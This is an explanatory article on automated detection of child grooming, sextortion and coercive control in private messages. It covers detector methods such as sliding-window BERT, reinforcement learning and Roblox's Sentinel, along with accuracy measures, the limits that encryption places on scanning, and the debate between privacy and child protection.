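# Automated detection of grooming and extortion in private messages: accuracy, false alarms, encryption and oversight

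## What counts as a coercive conversation, and who scans for one?

Automated detection of grooming and extortion uses software to search private conversations for signs that one person is sexually exploiting, blackmailing or controlling another. Game platforms, social networks and messaging services run such programs, called detectors, which score a message, chat or account and flag it when the score passes a set level. A flag can lead to a warning on the user's screen, a moderator's review or a report to the authorities. In the United States, companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police. Most concern images, but according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.4 million of that year's 21.3 million reports were about adults enticing children online. That was 158% more than in 2024, partly because a new law requires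 companies to report enticement.

### The harms

Grooming, which EU law calls solicitation of children, means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025), a reference work from an international network of child protection groups, describe it as contacting a child with the intent of luring or inciting the child to engage in sexual activity of any kind, online or in person. The Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention of 2007 requires states to punish an adult who proposes a meeting and then takes concrete steps towards it. But much abuse now happens entirely online, and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in 2024, does not require a meeting. Its offence requires only communication with the intent to commit a sexual offence against a child.

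*From Vulnerable to Resilient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how parents and teenagers respond to simulated approaches, reports that grooming can last from a few days to several years, and that the groomer is often someone the teenager already knows or someone who seems harmless. ECPAT cautions that slow grooming is no longer the most common form and that offenders now look for quick leverage, though the British police assessment it quotes on this dates from 2013.

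Sextortion means threatening to spread someone's sexual images to obtain money, more images or sexual acts. ECPAT advises against the word because it thinks it trivialises the crime, but police and NCMEC use it. In a warning to parents, FBI Cleveland (2024) divided the crime by motive. Some offenders seek sexual gratification and threaten to release the material unless the child produces more. Others want money, and NCMEC describes cases in which they demand it immediately after receiving the first image. Many victims of financial sextortion are teenage boys, and NCMEC knows of at least three dozen in the United States who have killed themselves. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025. Adults are victims too. An offender who has spent months grooming a child may also turn to threats once the child has sent a picture.

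Coercive control happens between partners, former partners or relatives. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI assistants respond to women in such relationships, describes it as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting, much of which now happens through phones and online accounts. It has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Under the UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the guidance that police must follow, the behaviour must be repeated or continuous, and must either make the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or cause distress serious enough to disrupt daily life. Physical violence need not occur. Detecting coercive control with software seems to be mostly a research subject so far. *SafeSpeech* (2025) presents a tool that analyses whole conversations for abuse, including coercive control and escalation.

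In all these harms, the evidence is spread over a conversation and may not appear in any single message. Roblox (2025), a game platform popular with children, gives the example of "Where are you from?", which resembles parts of known grooming chats but is also a common question between strangers. Roblox therefore sends messages like this to a reviewer only when they form a continued pattern. Matt Kaufman, the company's chief safety officer, said in remarks reported by TechSpot that its older filters judged a line or a few lines of text, while grooming becomes apparent "over a very long period of time". A request for a partner's location is just as ambiguous, unless it is the tenth that day and the partner is punished for ignoring it. Sextortion is a partial exception, because a single message can contain an explicit threat.

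Some of what makes a chat criminal is not in the text. A detector cannot directly observe the sender's age, the intent behind a compliment, or the effect on the victim that an English court would want proved. Zhang and colleagues note that grooming can be hard to tell from friendship or romance, so software can both miss cases and flag innocent ones.

### Three detection tasks

Companies scan for known images, new images and suspicious text. People debating scanning often treat these as one practice, although the technology and error rates have little in common. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on voluntary scanning in the EU, discusses them separately.

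Matching known images is the simplest kind of detection. A service computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each picture and compares it with the hashes of pictures that analysts have confirmed as abuse. NCMEC shares a list of more than 12.1 million such hashes with 78 companies. Some hashing methods still find a picture after someone has cropped or resized it, but none finds a picture that is not on the list. For PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching tool, the Commission repeats an estimate of no more than one false match in 50 billion, but that estimate does not apply to detecting grooming.

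A new image has no fingerprint on any list, so a service needs a classifier, which is software that has learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. It outputs a probability and makes more mistakes than fingerprint matching does.

Detecting grooming and extortion depends mostly on judging text, which is harder still. According to the Commission, a tool rates a conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into one estimated probability that it is grooming. A high rating can send the conversation to a human reviewer. The Commission adds that such tools find patterns but cannot deduce the substance of what people write. That limit does not keep a flagged chat private, because the reviewer reads it.

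In 2024, human reviewers rejected 0.54% of the items that Google's hash matching had flagged. By comparison, moderators at Yubo, a social app, took no action on 13% of the cases flagged by its tools for detecting new images and grooming, down from 20% the year before.

### Who scans, and what they can read

Game and social platforms can read most messages sent through them because their servers hold the messages in readable form. Roblox has more than 111 million users a day, who send about 6.1 billion chat messages, and its software analyses the text in one-minute snapshots. Users cannot share images in its chat, so there is little besides text to scan. The Commission's list of text tools also includes those of Yubo, the streaming site Twitch, and Meta, whose classifier combines language analysis with metadata (data about messages and accounts rather than their words). Microsoft developed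 another text tool, Project Artemis, with Roblox, the messaging app Kik, the dating company The Meet Group and the child safety organisation Thorn.

The number of companies that actually scan text is harder to establish. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo filed reports with the Commission for 2023 and 2024, but only Yubo reported detecting solicitation. Just over 300 companies sent reports of any kind to NCMEC in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total.

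Dating apps can read their users' chats too, unless the chats are end-to-end encrypted. Grindr, a dating app, and Wizz, an app for meeting new people, both report to NCMEC, but more than half of each company's 2025 reports lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC has since seen significant improvement from Grindr. A report can begin with a user's complaint, so these figures don't measure how much chat either company scans.

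End-to-end encryption prevents a service from reading messages because the keys that unlock them stay on the participants' devices. According to Newswav's *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing*, Signal, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Apple's iMessage and Google Messages encrypt this way by default, while Telegram offers it as an option and Snapchat applies it to photos and videos. A participant can still report an encrypted chat, and information around the messages may remain visible to the service. Ofcom, the British regulator, will let platforms judge an encrypted group by its profile picture or description, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). Instagram withdrew its optional end-to-end encryption on 8 May 2026, so Meta can now read all direct messages there. TikTok has decided not to introduce it.

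Client-side scanning bypasses encryption without breaking it. Software on the user's own device checks content before the app encrypts it, or after the app decrypts it, and reports matches to someone else. Phone makers could do this scanning, since an operating system can reach content that a messaging service cannot. In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister, announced a plan under which companies such as Apple and Google would scan devices for nude images. Scanning text on the device would go beyond that plan. Signal called the plan "mass surveillance", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026). In November Ofcom stated that it has no power under existing law to regulate devices, and EU negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out of their planned rules, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) records.

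An on-device warning checks messages on the phone and shows the result only to the user. For example, the phone might blur a picture that it classes as a nude and ask a child whether to open it. A false alarm therefore briefly annoys the user, but no stranger reads the chat. However, nobody else learns of a true alarm either, so the child has to act on it alone.

Parental and school monitoring tools also work around encryption when they run on a child's device, because messages appear there in readable form. Their coverage depends on what the parent or school has installed and which accounts it manages. Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools, is among the companies that report to NCMEC. Zhang and colleagues object that such tools require access to teenagers' personal data and share it with parents or platforms. Teenagers may have good reasons to keep some conversations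 from either.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector scans 1,000 chats, 30 of them harmful. The results below are invented, but the share of harmful chats matches PAN12, a collection of chat logs that researchers use to test grooming detectors. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (Hamm and McKeever, 2025) reports that 3% of PAN12 conversations include a groomer.

| | Harmful chats | Harmless chats | Total |
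|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 944 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all scanned chats that are harmful, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. Recall is the share of harmful chats that the detector flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless chats that it flags, here 26 of 970, or 2.7%. Precision is the share of flagged chats that are harmful, here 24 of 50, or 48%. A company could truthfully advertise that this detector wrongly flags fewer than 3% of harmless chats, even though more than half of its flags are mistakes.

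Accuracy, the share of all chats that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here. This detector is right about 968 of every 1,000 chats, while software that never flagged anything would be right about 970.

The company chooses the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a chat. With a higher threshold, reviewers see fewer harmless chats, but the detector misses more harmful ones, so recall and precision mean little unless they are measured at the same threshold.

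Official documents confuse these measures. The Commission gives Yubo's "accuracy rate" for grooming as 87%, but defines it as the share of flagged cases that moderators confirmed. That is precision, which does not show how much grooming Yubo misses. The Commission also equates 99% precision for Thorn's image classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate. Both figures can be true only if at least nine in every hundred scanned images are abuse images. By the Commission's own figures, Microsoft identified about three such items per million it processed.

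### The disagreement

The dispute is over whether protecting some children early justifies software scanning everyone's messages. Matching known images finds abuse that has already happened, while scanning text can, in the Commission's view, catch grooming before the child has sent a picture. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in the first half of 2025 to its grooming detector, and says that it caught many before anyone could have filed a complaint. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, said that its systems alerted staff to more than 1,400 reports a day whose chats or images indicated that a child was at imminent risk. Child protection advocates believe an adult might still reach each of these children in time.

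One argument against scanning is that nearly everyone scanned is having harmless conversations, and some of them are victims themselves. The Safety Net project, which advises those who support survivors of domestic violence, points out in *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* that survivors and young people often use private messages to disclose harm and ask for help. It warns that an abuser or a court might later use those messages against them. On this view, confidentiality itself protects people, and a service cannot remove it only for groomers.

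Meta's internal analysis projected that encrypting messages by default could cut its abuse reports to NCMEC by around 65%. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail*, a critique of Instagram's decision, accepts that this is a real drawback but argues that a company being able to see a message is not the same as stopping the harm.

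## How does software recognise grooming in a chat?

Evidence of grooming builds up over a conversation, so a detector has to combine many messages before it flags anything. Detectors differ in how much text they score at once, how they combine the scores and when they raise a flag. Waiting for more messages gives the software more evidence but also gives the groomer more time with the child.

Most early research analysed finished chats to help prosecutors, so it did not consider how early grooming could be detected. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) instead have the software process the chat so far after each new message and either raise a warning or wait. It never declares an ongoing chat safe, because grooming can follow a harmless beginning.

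### A sliding window over the chat

Vogt and colleagues use a language model to label a window of 50 messages as grooming or not grooming. The window moves along one message at a time, so the model labels messages 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on. Windows at the start of a chat must be shorter, since one version typically warned after only 18 messages. The program counts how many of the last ten windows the model labelled as grooming and warns when the count is high enough. The team calls this threshold "skepticism" and set it to 5 in its main experiments.

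Suppose the threshold is five and four of the last ten windows are labelled as grooming. The program gives no warning. If the model also labels the next window as grooming, and the window that drops out of the count was labelled harmless, the count rises to five and the program warns. Strictly, Vogt and colleagues require the count to exceed the threshold. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators*, reuse the method but require the count only to reach it. That version seems to be the workable one, because Vogt and colleagues also tested a threshold of 10, and a count out of ten can never exceed that.

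The program counts windows because a single label is unreliable. The team trained the model on chat segments that end wherever the conversation paused for more than 25 minutes, and these segments often open with a greeting. A sliding window usually starts mid-conversation, so its text looks different from the training text. A few wrong labels don't matter as long as the count stays below the threshold.

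The language model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Earlier grooming detectors represented a chat by the words in it, regardless of context, and the team suspects these detectors mostly caught chats with telltale vocabulary, such as sexual terms. BERT represents each word based on the words around it, which may help with innuendo. The team tried two standard sizes of BERT and a smaller version that runs on a phone.

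A higher threshold improves precision but lowers recall, and here it also delays the warning. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a similar detector without collecting users' chats on a central server. It also gave later warnings when they required higher scores from individual windows so that it would wrongly flag only 1% of harmless segments. Vogt and colleagues did not consider their models ready for real use, partly because adult volunteers posing as children had written the victims' side of the grooming chats.

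### Measuring accuracy and speed together

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented detector from the earlier table, with a precision of 48% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.60. But F1 ignores time, and a detector that warned only at the last message of every grooming chat could still have a perfect score. Vogt and colleagues therefore use a latency-weighted F1, a measure that other researchers had developed for detecting depression in social media posts. The warning latency, *l*, is the number of messages exchanged before the warning, and each latency carries a penalty:

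penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

A warning after the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the latency grows. The constant *p* sets how fast it rises. A detector's speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it caught, and the final score is:

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

Choosing *p* means deciding how late is too late for a warning. Researchers usually set it so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median length of a chat. The grooming chats in this collection had a median length of 1,055 messages, and the team thought a warning at that point would be far too late. They set the penalty to reach 0.5 at 90 messages instead, by which point the typical chat contained about 20 messages that annotators had labelled as grooming. This gives *p* = ln 3 / 89, or about 0.0123.

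Suppose the invented detector typically warns after 30 messages. Then *p*(*l* − 1) is 0.0123 × 29, or about 0.36, which gives a penalty of about 0.18 and a speed of 0.82. The latency-weighted F1 is 0.60 × 0.82, or 0.49. If the detector typically warned after 90 messages, its speed would be 0.50 and its score 0.30.

This measure is useful for comparing detectors, but it has limits. Because speed depends on the median, a detector that warned after 20 messages in just over half of the chats and after 2,000 in the rest would be scored as equally fast as one that always warned after 20. Latency is also measured in messages, not days, and 90 messages can take one evening or several months. The 90-message mark is only a rough midpoint, since the number varied between chats with a standard deviation of about 200. Vogt and colleagues thought it would be better to set *p* separately for each chat.

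### Deciding after every message

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, criticise the labels used to train the sliding-window model. Those labels apply to a whole chat, so every segment of a grooming chat counts as grooming, even one that contains only small talk. A model trained this way is likely to flag small talk as grooming. When the team ran the sliding-window method on grooming chats, nearly half of its warnings came at messages unrelated to grooming, and another 29% came at ordinary exchanges of personal information.

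An and colleagues trained their own detector on labels for single messages. The labels are based on luring communication theory, a 2007 account by communication researchers of how offenders entrap children. Annotators had already used the theory to label an older collection of chats, and An and colleagues sorted those labels into risky and not risky.

| Label | What the message does | Risky? |
|---|---|---|
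| Personal information | Exchanges details and builds trust, as in many harmless chats | No |
| Grooming | Introduces sexual topics | Yes |
| Approach | Moves towards physical contact | Yes |
| Other | None of these | No |

("Grooming" is narrower here than in ordinary use, where it covers the whole process.)

Training has two stages. In the first, a language model called RoBERTa estimates whether a message is risky, based on that message and up to 50 earlier ones. A detector that warned at the first message rated as risky would raise many false alarms. The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error with numerical rewards. After each message, the software either lets the chat continue or stops it with a warning, and the outcome determines the reward.

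| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Warning at a risky message | + speed |
| Warning at a message that is not risky | − speed |
| No warning yet, chat continues | 0 |
| Harmless chat ends without a warning | + 1 |
| Grooming chat ends without a warning | − 1 |

Speed is 1 minus the penalty at the message where the warning comes, so an early warning brings a bigger gain if it is right and a bigger loss if it is wrong. The team adopted the suggestion to set *p* separately for each chat. In grooming chats, the penalty reaches 0.5 after 20 risky messages.

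If the speed is 0.82 at message 30 of a chat and message 30 has a 60% chance of being risky, the average reward for warning then is 0.82 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.16. If the software could be 90% sure by message 90, when the speed is 0.50, the average reward for warning then would be 0.50 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.40, so waiting is better. If it were already 90% sure at message 30, warning at once would be better, with an average reward of about 0.66. An and colleagues also tried a flat reward of plus or minus 1, which produced a faster but much less precise detector. They added the reward for staying silent through a harmless chat because the software otherwise tended to warn too soon.

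These rewards treat wrongly suspecting someone and failing to protect a child as equally bad, which is a moral judgement. Suppose the speed is 0.82 at message 30 of a harmless chat and of a grooming chat. A false alarm in the harmless chat earns −0.82 where silence would have earned 1, a loss of 1.82. Missing the groomer earns −1 where a warning would have earned 0.82, also a loss of 1.82. Some people would give protecting the child far more weight. Others would point out that harmless chats are so much more common that even rare false alarms could affect more people. Vogt and colleagues thought each service should decide the balance through its own ethical assessment.

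The team also counts a warning as correct only if it falls on a risky message. The argument is that a warning at a greeting is a lucky guess, and software that warns at greetings will do the same in harmless chats. But a child who is being groomed benefits from a warning whenever it comes. By the older measure, which counts any warning in a grooming chat as correct, the first-stage model did better than the one with reinforcement learning. The second stage therefore seems to improve mainly the timing of warnings rather than the choice of chats to flag.

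Strangers ask each other personal questions all the time, so classing such questions as harmless avoids false alarms. But it also means that the software learns not to flag the trust-building stage, and a warning will normally come only once the conversation has turned sexual. The training set contained just 77 grooming chats with these labels, which An and colleagues consider too few to cover the ways offenders vary their approach. The labels also describe only the offender's strategy, not the child's responses.

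The detector takes about 23 milliseconds per message on one graphics card, which is fast enough to follow a live chat. It would still be expensive to run on a large platform. If each card processed one message at a time, checking the 6.1 billion messages that Roblox users send each day would take about 1,600 cards running around the clock.

### Roblox Sentinel

Sentinel, the grooming detector Roblox has run since late 2024, compares messages with examples. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Sentinel treats the lists as arrows in space and measures their similarity by the angle between them. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0.

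Roblox's software compares each new message with a collection of harmful examples and a collection of ordinary ones. In 2025 the harmful collection held about 13,000 snippets of conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. The ordinary examples come from long-standing users with no safety violations, and include slang and game talk that a detector trained on general text might misread. Roblox calls the harmful collection "negative" in its article but "positive" in its code.

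In the published code, a message's score depends on the ratio of its similarity to the harmful examples to its similarity to the ordinary ones. A score above 0.1 means the message is closer to the harmful examples. When the comparison is inconclusive, the code sets the score to 0.

Most messages from a groomer may be innocent, so an average over all of them would hide the few that matter. Sentinel instead calculates skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of scores is:

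skewness = average of (score − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

Suppose one user sends 20 messages, of which two score 0.8 and the other 18 score 0. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The two high scores are each 0.72 above the mean, which gives 0.373 when cubed, and the other 18 are 0.08 below it, which gives almost zero. The average of the 20 cubes is about 0.037, so the skewness is about 2.7. A second user sends 20 messages that all score 0.08. The mean is the same, but the scores do not vary, so the skewness counts as 0. The two users can therefore be distinguished by skewness but not by their average score.

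Skewness does not measure how harmful the unusual messages are. If the first user's two messages had scored 0.2 instead of 0.8, the skewness would still be 2.7. A user with 20 high scores in 200 messages also gets 2.7, which supports Roblox's argument that skewness does not penalise people for being talkative. But a single high score among 100 zeros gives about 9.9, so skewness still depends partly on how much someone writes. Roblox reports that one message is never enough for a human review and that it also corrects for volume, so its system must do more than apply this formula. Its article does not explain the correction.

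Sentinel groups messages by sender, while the sliding window follows one chat. If someone sends similar messages to several children, all those messages count towards the same profile, even if no single chat contains much suspicious content. But the published code leaves out the children's replies, so it treats a question about where a child lives the same way whether the child asked it first or has tried twice to change the subject.

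Working from examples is useful because real grooming chats are scarce. With the published code, a platform can cover a new pattern by adding examples of it, without retraining the language model. At Roblox, analysts review what Sentinel flags, and their decisions are used to update the collections of examples. The harmful examples all come from cases that moderators have recognised, so an approach that nobody has recognised yet will get a high score only if it resembles a known one.

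### Sentinel 2.0

Roblox released the code for Sentinel in August 2025. The documentation in *Sentinel* (2025) describes a "high-recall candidate generator", which means it is designed to miss fewer cases even if that produces more false alarms, and people make the final judgement. Version 2.0 followed in August 2026 through ROOST, an organisation Roblox helped to found that shares open safety software.

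The new version adds an evaluation tool. A platform supplies groups of messages already labelled as harmful or ordinary. The tool scores the messages once, which is the slow part, and then compares different ways of combining the scores. Roblox's *Sentinel* sets out several, including skewness, the highest score, the average of the three highest and a percentile. For each method, the tool reports precision, recall and false positive rate at a chosen threshold. A platform can then choose a method based on its own chats, and ROOST expects each platform to supply its own examples. However, if half of the test groups are harmful, precision will look far better than it would in real traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

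Version 2.0 also shows reviewers why a message scored highly by listing the examples it most resembles. If the platform has deleted the original text of those examples, reviewers see only a row number. Platforms therefore have to choose between explaining flags properly and not keeping excerpts from abused children's conversations. Roblox attributes nearly 70% of the child-endangerment cases it detected in the year to 7 August 2026 to Sentinel's early detection, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. That percentage excludes the cases Roblox missed, and nobody knows how many there were.

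### Large language models

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can classify a chat from written instructions and a handful of examples, whereas BERT needs thousands of labelled segments. This makes them attractive in a field with so little data, and is one reason why *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) uses such a model to find harassment in private conversations.

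They can also process much more text at once. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of research on bullying, describes a shift from judging single sentences to judging whole sessions, including conversation histories and records of how users have interacted. It adds that a model can name the target, the type of abuse and the passage that supports its conclusion. A moderator can check this more easily than a probability alone. Grooming, like bullying, often escalates over many messages, so the same approach should work for it, although the survey describes practical deployment as still difficult.

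More context does not always help. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million messages from public servers of four Roblox games and divided them into 38,856 blocks of 50. They chose that length partly because language models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. BERT worked on the same number of messages in 2021. Fixed blocks may be worse than a sliding window in one respect, because they can split an exchange in two, leaving the model to label each half without the other.

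Kaushik and colleagues labelled 2,000 blocks by hand and used them to compare four models. The best was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. The unsafe category included bullying, profanity and other violations as well as grooming, so these figures do not measure how well the model recognises grooming alone. Newer models may well do better. The researchers ran the models on their own computers to avoid sending children's chats to an outside company. They used the best model only as a first filter, and people then reviewed a sample of the flagged blocks.

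Grooming appears to happen in public chat as well as in private messages. Kaushik and colleagues reviewed 80 blocks of public game chat that a model had tagged as grooming, and judged 54 of the tags correct. This casts doubt on the older assumption that groomers avoid group chats because others might notice them, which led Vogt and colleagues to use only conversations between two people. Public chat has several people talking at once, so a detector there also has to work out who is answering whom.

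Cost limits what platforms can do with these models. Roblox's daily messages would fill about 122 million blocks of 50 messages, and running a large model on all of them would be slow and expensive. ROOST says organisations can already combine models, using a small one to filter most of the text and a larger one to examine what remains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the models ROOST suggests for this, works from a written policy, so a platform can change what it looks for by editing the policy. The larger model can correct the small model's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the chats that the small model did not flag. The recall of the whole system therefore cannot be higher than that of its first stage.

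### Signals from the account

Some signs of grooming can't be seen in any one conversation. Thorn's *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17, about a quarter had experienced some form of online sexual interaction in 2025. Such contact can develop over time, yet a moderator may see only a single violation. An account's history may show links between incidents that look unrelated.

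Researchers have long used people's behaviour in a chat, as well as the text, to detect grooming. In 2017 Claudia Cardei and Traian Rebedea included features such as the number of questions a person asks. Roblox has a separate classifier for personal information, which distinguishes between asking for it, giving it and trying to move someone to another app. The question "What school do you go to" contains no personal data, but ROOST gives it as an example of a message that a safety team would want to know about. Roblox recommends a threshold of 0.60 for requests and 0.10 for attempts to move a user elsewhere. Scores for different labels are not strictly comparable, but a low threshold usually means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases. That would make sense here, because Roblox can no longer read the conversation once a child has moved to another app.

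The number of people an account contacts could be a strong signal. An adult who writes to dozens of unfamiliar children in a week deserves attention almost regardless of what the messages say. Neither the sliding window nor the method of An and colleagues uses this number, and Sentinel uses it only indirectly, by combining a sender's messages. The European Commission has noted that Meta's classifier uses metadata, and contact patterns are an obvious kind to include. But these patterns can mislead, since a youth coach or a popular player may have innocent reasons to write to many children.

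An age gap can change what a message means. A compliment or an invitation to meet is unremarkable between two 14-year-olds but alarming when a man of 40 sends it to one. Vogt and colleagues expected the ages in user profiles to be very helpful but warned that services rarely verify them and that groomers often lie about their age. In 2025 Roblox required an age estimate from a picture of the face before users could chat more freely with people they knew. In letters to Roblox, Ofcom pressed for "highly effective" age checks, so that strangers cannot contact children at all. Such checks would give a detector better evidence and might prevent some of the conversations it now has to judge, but they would do much less against a groomer the child already knows.

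## How does detecting extortion differ from detecting grooming?

Grooming can give a detector weeks of messages, while financial sextortion can be over in a day. Lauren Coffren of NCMEC, quoted in FEDagent's *Report Details Changing Nature of Financial Sextortion; Teenage Boys Majority Victims*, said that winning a child's trust used to take days, weeks or even months, but now "it's happening within minutes and hours". The offender usually poses as another teenager, sends a sexual picture, gets one in return and soon demands money. Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), an analysis of reports made to NCMEC between 2020 and 2023, describes rapid, aggressive exchanges with little of the slow trust-building that earlier cases often involved.

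Other extortion is slower. In the survey for Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), 285 of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had threatened them with a sexual image while they were under 18. Of the 124 who had knowingly shared the image, 17% received the first threat within a day, but 31% received it more than a month later. The first threat came within a day for 29% of the 56 who knew the offender only online and 7% of the 65 who knew the offender in person. These two groups are small, so the percentages are rough.

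A warning would help most before the child sends a picture, but at that point the chat may contain only a few flirtatious messages. The later threat is much easier to recognise. Thorn found offenders sending identical threats to different victims, so even simple text matching might catch some threats. The offender already has the picture when the threat arrives, but a flag can still help a victim who has not yet paid, because paying often fails to end the demands. Among victims who mentioned paying in reports to NCMEC, 27% described further demands.

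Software can score a message almost instantly, so the slow part is how people handle the flag. According to Thorn, the median time between a sextortion incident and Facebook's or Instagram's report to NCMEC had risen to more than a month by August 2023, although early data for that November suggested it had fallen again. Some of the delay may come from victims who complain late. A report made a month after the incident can help police find the offender but cannot interrupt the extortion.

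### Scale and victims

NCMEC (2026) received 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from 36,000 in 2024, and more than 80,000 reports of sextortion of all kinds in 2025. According to CyberScoop, the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports that year and referred about 5,700 of them to NCMEC, which suggests that most came from adults. IC3 (2026), the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, recorded 89,129 extortion complaints, but that category includes more than sexual blackmail.

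Most extortion victims in reports to the authorities are teenage boys. Boys aged 14 to 17 made up 90% of the victims Thorn detected in NCMEC's data. In the UK, a helpline for children whose sexual images are circulating online received 394 sextortion reports in 2025, 98% of them from boys, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026).

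In Thorn's survey, by contrast, 26% of women and girls had received such threats as minors, compared with 20% of men and boys. Male victims were more likely to face demands for money (36% against 13%), and female victims were more likely to face demands for further images (43% against 29%). Only 22% of all victims faced a demand for money, so a detector that looked only for payment demands would miss most of the extortion in the survey. Official reports may also understate how often girls are threatened.

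All these figures are uncertain. In Thorn's previous survey, 6% of respondents reported such threats, compared with 24% in this one. Thorn thinks extortion has grown, but also that the question's position near the end of the earlier survey may have lowered the earlier figure. The earlier survey included children as young as nine, which probably lowered it further. The number of reports from each company also depends on how hard it looks for extortion. Instagram filed a clear majority of the sextortion reports Thorn studied, even though reports from the public mentioned Snapchat almost as often as Instagram.

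### Signals from accounts

With so little text to analyse, a service can look at the account instead. Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) announced software that looks for signs that an account may be engaged in sextortion, though the company acknowledged that these signs "aren't necessarily evidence" that the account has broken its rules. Meta's *Our New Education Campaign to Help Protect Teens From Sextortion Scams* (2024) named only one signal, how new the account is, but added that the company trains its software to recognise features that scammers' profiles share.

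Meta's announcements do not confirm that it detects extortion using any of the other signals that seem obvious, such as messages to many unfamiliar teenagers, an interest in their follower lists, or an exchange of pictures followed by a request for money. Meta does treat adults whom teenagers have blocked as potentially suspicious, but as part of its wider child safety work. Keeping the full list of signals secret makes sense because publishing it would help scammers avoid detection, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the signals are fair.

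The age of an account is useful partly because a new account has no history to analyze. Roblox's Sentinel, for example, looks for a pattern across many messages from one sender, but a scammer may finish with a victim before a pattern forms. Most people with new accounts are not scammers, so Meta varies its response with the strength of the signals, either sending a follow request to the teenager's spam folder or blocking it. An honest newcomer might lose a follow request, but this is much less harmful than a mistaken report to the police, so Meta can accept more false alarms. Its announcements do not include the number of false alarms.

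Signals can also link accounts to each other. Michigan Public's *Meta takes down thousands of Instagram and Facebook accounts linked to sextortion* (2024) reports that Meta removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria in July 2024, including a network of 2,500 that belonged to a group of about 20 people. That is roughly 125 accounts per person, so identifying one account could expose many others. The accounts mainly targeted adult men in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches Safety Features To Protect Teens On Instagram, Prevent Sextortion*.

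A single company often has only part of the evidence. Offenders commonly meet a child on one app and continue on another, and NCMEC has seen many of them move to private or encrypted apps sooner than before. The first company may then have only a friendly greeting, while the second has a threat from an account it knows nothing about. Meta shares signals about sextortion accounts with other companies through Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. This helps only if the other app's company takes part. In Thorn's survey, 39% of victims threatened through technology received threats by text message or iMessage.

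### Making extortion harder

Companies can also interfere with the steps that extortion depends on without being sure who the extortionists are. Most of the published detail on this comes from Meta.

Some of Meta's measures limit contact. By default, an Instagram user under 18 receives messages only from people they follow or are already connected to. If Meta suspects an account of sextortion, it hides the "Message" button on teenagers' profiles from that account, even when the two are already connected. Any message requests that account sends go to the recipient's hidden folder without a notification. Instagram shows people already chatting with such an account a notice encouraging them to report threats. Another notice tells teenagers when the other person may be in a different country, because scammers often lie about where they live.

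Other measures weaken the extortion threat itself. A scammer who can see a boy's follower list knows whom to send his picture to, so Meta hides these lists from suspected accounts, along with the names of people who liked the boy's posts and the photos in which others have tagged him. This doesn't stop a classmate who already knows the victim's friends. These measures have no obvious equivalent in grooming, where the offender wants the relationship to stay secret.

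Instagram blurs pictures that appear to contain nudity and warns the sender and the recipient. The check runs on the phone, so it works in encrypted chats too, and it is on by default for users under 18. The warnings could interrupt a common step in financial sextortion. In 70% of the reports that explained how the offender obtained a picture, Thorn found signs that the child had sent one in return for the offender's. But a warning about sending pictures cannot protect children who are blackmailed with images they never sent. In the same reports, 11% came from children who had sent no picture and were blackmailed with a fake or someone else's image. In Thorn's later survey, 13% of victims said that the offender had used AI to make a fake nude of them.

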